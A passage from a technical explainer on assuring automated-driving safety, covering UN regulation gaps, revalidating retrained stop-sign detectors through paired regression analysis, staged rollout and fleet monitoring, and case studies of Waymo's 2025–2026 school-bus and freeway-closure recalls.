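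The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, supported adoption but listed many gaps in the draft. The draft required an independent review of the safety case without stating whether the reviewer could be an employee or what qualifications they needed. It also did not set how often audits had to take place and gave no guidance on how many scenarios were sufficient. The Alliance added that no country yet had the expertise to assess safety cases at the depth the draft envisaged. The Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but an assessor would face the same gaps.

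Some problems remain after the vote. In October, the United Kingdom reported that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Proposed guidance would let manufacturers choose how to compare their systems with a "competent and careful human driver", without favouring any approach (GlobalAutoRegs). One manufacturer could compare crash rates, while another compares behaviour in selected scenarios.

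For AI components, even more depends on the assessor. The proposal that led to a UN working group on the subject states that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop such components (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*). The group's draft reference document identifies risks at five stages, from specification to monitoring in use (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). In October, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that authorities would audit alongside safety management. It would cover data, model development, verification and changes, but would set no technical requirements for the AI itself. Such an audit could reveal that a company never measures its label errors, but would not show whether an error rate of 0.001 is good enough.

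The UN group on automated driving has a mandate to amend both rules, with final drafts due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). Until then, the rules set no maximum miss rate for a stop-sign detector and no confidence level for showing that a detector meets one. One authority could accept an expert's estimate that the car spends 0.05% of its time outside the intended conditions, while another could reject the estimate because nobody measured that time.

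## Revalidating after updates and in operation

A developer finds that a stop-sign detector already in service misses too many signs behind branches. The developer adds images of such signs to the training data and retrains the network, which changes its weights. The code and the hazard analysis stay the same, but the detector's output may now differ for any image.

This happens because every image passes through the same weights. Let g(A) list how strongly each weight affects the detector's score for image A. A small training step of size η that raises this score also changes the score of another image, B, by about

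Δs(B) ≈ η · g(A) · g(B),

where the product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Take a network with two weights, a half-covered sign with g = (1, 2) and a clearly visible sign at night with g = (2, −1.5). With η = 0.05, the score of the half-covered sign rises by 0.05 × (1 + 4) = 0.25, from 0.30 to 0.55, so the detector now finds it at a threshold of 0.5. The score of the night sign changes by 0.05 × (2 − 3) = −0.05, from 0.53 to 0.48, and the detector loses it. In a network with millions of weights, nobody can tell from looking at two images whether improving one will harm the other.

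Teams reduce the damage by retraining on the old and new images together, but this protects performance only on the kinds of scene in the old images.

### 150 errors, of which 60 are new

In an illustrative test on 100,000 signs, the old version misses 200 and the new one 150. The new version finds 110 signs that the old one missed, but misses 60 that the old one found. Two equally good versions would differ this much less than once in 5,000 tests, so the average has almost certainly improved. (Both would still fail the basic test of Kläs and colleagues, which permits 148 misses.)

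Whether the car has become safer depends on which signs make up the 60. The last column of the table gives an assumed probability that a miss ends in a collision.

| Kind of sign | Old misses | Fixed | New | Misses now | Collisions per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half covered | 120 | 90 | 5 | 35 | 0.01 |
| Far away | 60 | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0.001 |
| Near and clearly visible, at night | 20 | 2 | 40 | 58 | 0.05 |

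The old version would cause 120 × 0.01 + 60 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.05 ≈ 2.3 collisions per 100,000 signs, and the new one would cause 3.3. The update therefore raises the risk by almost half, even though it reduces misses by a quarter.

The two totals alone would not have shown this. To find regressions, the team has to run both versions on the same images and compare the results image by image. Machine-learning researchers call the 60 cases negative flips. With so few, people can look at every one, sort them by condition and judge their severity. The team should also list signs that the detector still finds but with a much lower score, since a later version may miss them.

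Some flips come from chance in the training process, such as the random starting weights. The team can check this by retraining on the old images alone with a different random start. If that also produces about 60 new misses, the added images are probably not the cause. The misses are equally dangerous whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on it.

A paired comparison can't reveal regressions in conditions that the test set hardly covers. If the test set contains 50 signs behind scaffolding and the new version finds them all, its miss rate for such signs could still be 6%.

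### What to repeat after a change

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during operation, including field data, field risk and the periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. It lists retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment together. Re-approval is easy to skip, but passing the tests again is not enough if the argument connecting them to the car's safety no longer holds.

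The first step is an impact analysis, in which the team checks each piece of evidence in the assurance argument to see whether the change could alter it.

| Change | What usually carries over | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Hazard analysis, encounter rates, checked labels of the test images | Miss counts for each condition, robustness sweeps, monitor tests, closed-loop runs |
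| New camera | Hazard analysis, encounter rates | The same tests, with images from the new camera |
| New chip, same weights | Datasets and labels | The final test and the delay measurements, on the new chip |
| New planner | The detector's miss counts | Closed-loop runs, and the share of misses that end in a collision |
| Larger ODD | Results for the old conditions | Hazard analysis, encounter rates and tests for the added conditions |

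The runtime monitor is easy to overlook after a detector update because the monitor itself hasn't changed. In the example of Kläs and colleagues, it flagged 42.5% of the old detector's misses. If it flags the same share of the 90 old misses that remain and none of the 60 new ones, it now flags 38 of 150, or 25%. Any risk reduction attributed to the monitor in the safety argument must be lowered accordingly.

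Counting the old version's good record as evidence for its successor can make an assessment too optimistic. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao showed in 2020 that this can happen when an assessor starts from the reliability estimate for the old software and then adds test results, even if the assessor is certain that the new software is better.

A safer way to reuse evidence is to bound the difference between versions. The new miss rate cannot exceed the old one plus the rate of new misses:

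p_new ≤ p_old + p_regression.

The two versions disagree on every sign where the new one regresses, and finding disagreements takes no labels. In the example, they disagree on 170 of 100,000 signs. At that rate, people would have to inspect about 1,700 disagreements over signs in unlabelled recordings of a million signs, plus those over false alarms. Renggli and colleagues used a similar method to reduce labelling in ease.ml/ci, a 2019 tool for testing successive versions of a model. The bound is valid only if the old miss rate still applies to the roads where the car now drives.

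The team also needs new tests for the original fault. Images used in retraining can't show that the repair works, so the team has to collect images of other half-covered signs, in other places and behind other objects. It should also test for false detections, because a detector retrained to find signs behind leaves may start to report signs in hedges where there are none.

### Staged release and withdrawal

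Developers usually release a new version in steps. They may first run it in shadow mode, in which it receives live sensor data but does not control the car. This is an open-loop test, with the limits described earlier. The new version then drives with a specialist behind the wheel, then in a small part of the fleet, and finally in the whole fleet.

The size of a rollout stage matters less than the number of relevant encounters it includes. Suppose a new version wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 1,000. A stage with 300 encounters with stopped school buses has only a 26% chance of revealing the fault, no matter how many other miles the cars drive. With 3,000 encounters, the chance is 95%.

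The team should set the conditions for withdrawing an update before releasing it, before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad result. One severe event might be enough, or a set number of less severe ones. Going back to the previous version restores the fault that prompted the update, so a developer may prefer to narrow the ODD, as Waymo did after the April flood, according to NHTSA.

### Monitoring the fleet

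Crashes are too rare to serve as the main signal that a system has become less safe in operation. Earlier warnings include hard braking, conflicting sensor readings, alarms from runtime monitors, requests for remote help and traffic citations. For a stop-sign detector, the distance at which it first reports each sign can give an even earlier warning. The developer can track this distance because the positions of most signs are available from the car or its map. If the typical distance drops from 85 to 75 metres over a winter, something has changed, perhaps because of a scratched lens, even though the cars have not yet missed a sign.

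A change in the inputs does not always invalidate earlier tests. For example, a test that covered rain still holds when rain becomes more frequent in November. Concept drift, in which the correct response to the same input changes, can make a test outdated without any visible change in the images. If a city changes which vehicles may use a lane, someone has to notice the new rule because the images may not show it.

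*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tesla chooses data for retraining. Software in customers' cars contains more than 200 triggers that look for discrepancies in the estimated position, speed and acceleration of other objects. Tesla labels the resulting recordings automatically and adds them to the training data and to a growing set of tests. It then retrains the network, tests it and returns it to shadow mode. Ullrich and colleagues note that moving from shadow mode to actual operation requires a safety argument, about which Tesla has published nothing further.

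Triggers find only errors that some rule or second model can detect. They also deliberately select difficult scenes, so the share of failures among those scenes cannot be used to estimate the failure rate on the road. The developer needs a random sample of ordinary driving to estimate that rate. The developer also has to keep new test recordings separate from new training recordings, by place as well as by date.

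**When a field result defeats a claim.** Suppose the claim is that the detector misses at most one sign in 20,000, and the fleet passes 100,000 independent signs a week. A detector exactly at that limit would miss five signs a week on average, and 11 or more in only 1.4% of weeks. But over a year of weekly checks, it would have about a 50% chance of reaching 11 at least once, so an alarm set at 11 misses would often be false. Setting the alarm at 14 lowers that chance to under 4%.

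A single event can disprove other claims. If the safety argument assumes that its list of hazards is complete, one incident with an unlisted cause shows that the list was incomplete. Likewise, one recurrence of a fault disproves the claim that a repair removed it.

The UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service, notify the authorities of safety-critical occurrences and submit periodic reports. Earlier UN guidance on testing automated vehicles gave three purposes for this monitoring and reporting: confirming the safety assessment made before release, finding new scenarios for testing, and sharing lessons with other manufacturers.

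### The school-bus remedy of November 2025

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software had long contained a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It did no known harm around school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the school bus, and the car moved on. The case resembles the retraining example because a change to prediction caused a fault in a planning feature that nobody had altered, although Waymo does not state whether it had retrained a model.

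The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. After validating a correction, Waymo installed it in steps between 5 and 17 November. In December, it recalled 3,067 vehicles that already had the correction. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

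The incidents continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by early December and 23 by late January. Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes one event after the remedy. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The immediate error was human, but the car also could not determine the answer itself, and it proceeded on one that contradicted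 a visible stop arm. Repairing the planning feature would not have prevented the incident.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the remedy had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Opening a query does not establish that the remedy failed, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public.

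Without that number, "most" is hard to interpret. The fault was widespread for about two months before the remedy, and almost a year passed between the remedy and the query. If NHTSA had counted 12 incidents before the remedy and 28 after, the monthly rate would have dropped from six to between two and three, even though 70% of the incidents came after it. So the remedy may have worked for the cause it addressed, but it clearly did not stop cars from passing school buses, which a claim about safety around school buses would have to cover. NHTSA has yet to establish the causes of the later incidents, and the public records do not show whether they resulted mostly from perception, prediction, planning or remote assistance.

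### Closed freeway lanes, June and November 2026

Waymo's next recurring problem involved roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events on three days. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

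In the filing, Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving other freeway hazards too much priority "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a planning fault and the second a perception fault, and Waymo does not say which occurred in each of the 13 events. The update addressed both and also made the car slow down when it detects possible roadworks. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June.

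It happened again on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the department's view that the incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

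Waymo responded that the Route 101 encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway trips in its other markets too, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each covered 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed lanes lists eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy for this problem, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times). The other recall followed a collision that occurred after a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

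The public records don't show why the June remedy was not enough. It may have worked only for layouts like those of April and May, or a later release may have undone part of it. Waymo could distinguish these explanations by replaying the May closures in simulation with both the June software and the current software. If only the current software enters the closed lanes, a later change caused a regression. If neither does, the autumn closures probably differed in some way that the tests for the June remedy didn't cover.

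### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo's reported crash record has improved with each publication. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's December 2025 claim of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. In June 2026, the company claimed 92% fewer. The newest figures are the reductions given earlier, 95% for serious crashes and 82% for crashes with injuries, which *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) still cites in November.

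These comparisons are Waymo's own, but NPR mentions two independent analyses that support the broader claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), shows a falling crash rate per mile, although accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

None of this contradicts the recalls. Suppose 0.1% of a fleet's miles are in roadworks, where it crashes ten times as often as human drivers, and that everywhere else it crashes 95% less often. If human drivers crash equally often in both settings, the fleet's overall rate relative to theirs is

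0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.06,

or 94% fewer crashes. The roadworks lower the headline figure by one percentage point, while the people working there face ten times the usual danger. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has published a crash rate for Waymo in construction zones.)

Crash statistics also leave out violations that end without a collision. A car that passes a school bus while no child is crossing doesn't add to the crash count. The 13 freeway events in the June filing, for which Waymo lists no crash, didn't add to it either. Themileage behind these statistics covers many software versions. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, so more than a third of the 271 million miles it had driven by June 2026 came before the release that caused the school-bus fault.

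Even for a real crash, a comparison with a human driver depends on the moment at which it starts. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that by its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This compares only how the car and the driver would react once the child appeared. NHTSA is also examining how the car is meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, since a driver who had slowed down earlier might not have hit the child at all.

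Finally, cars in a fleet run the same software, so they repeat each other's mistakes in a way that individual drivers do not. This is why seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on the same day. A successful repair also reaches every car within days. Shared software affects how much evidence Waymo needs before it returns to the freeway. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, it needs about 3,000 independent closures without an incursion, and a hundred cars that pass the same row of cones provide little more evidence than one car.
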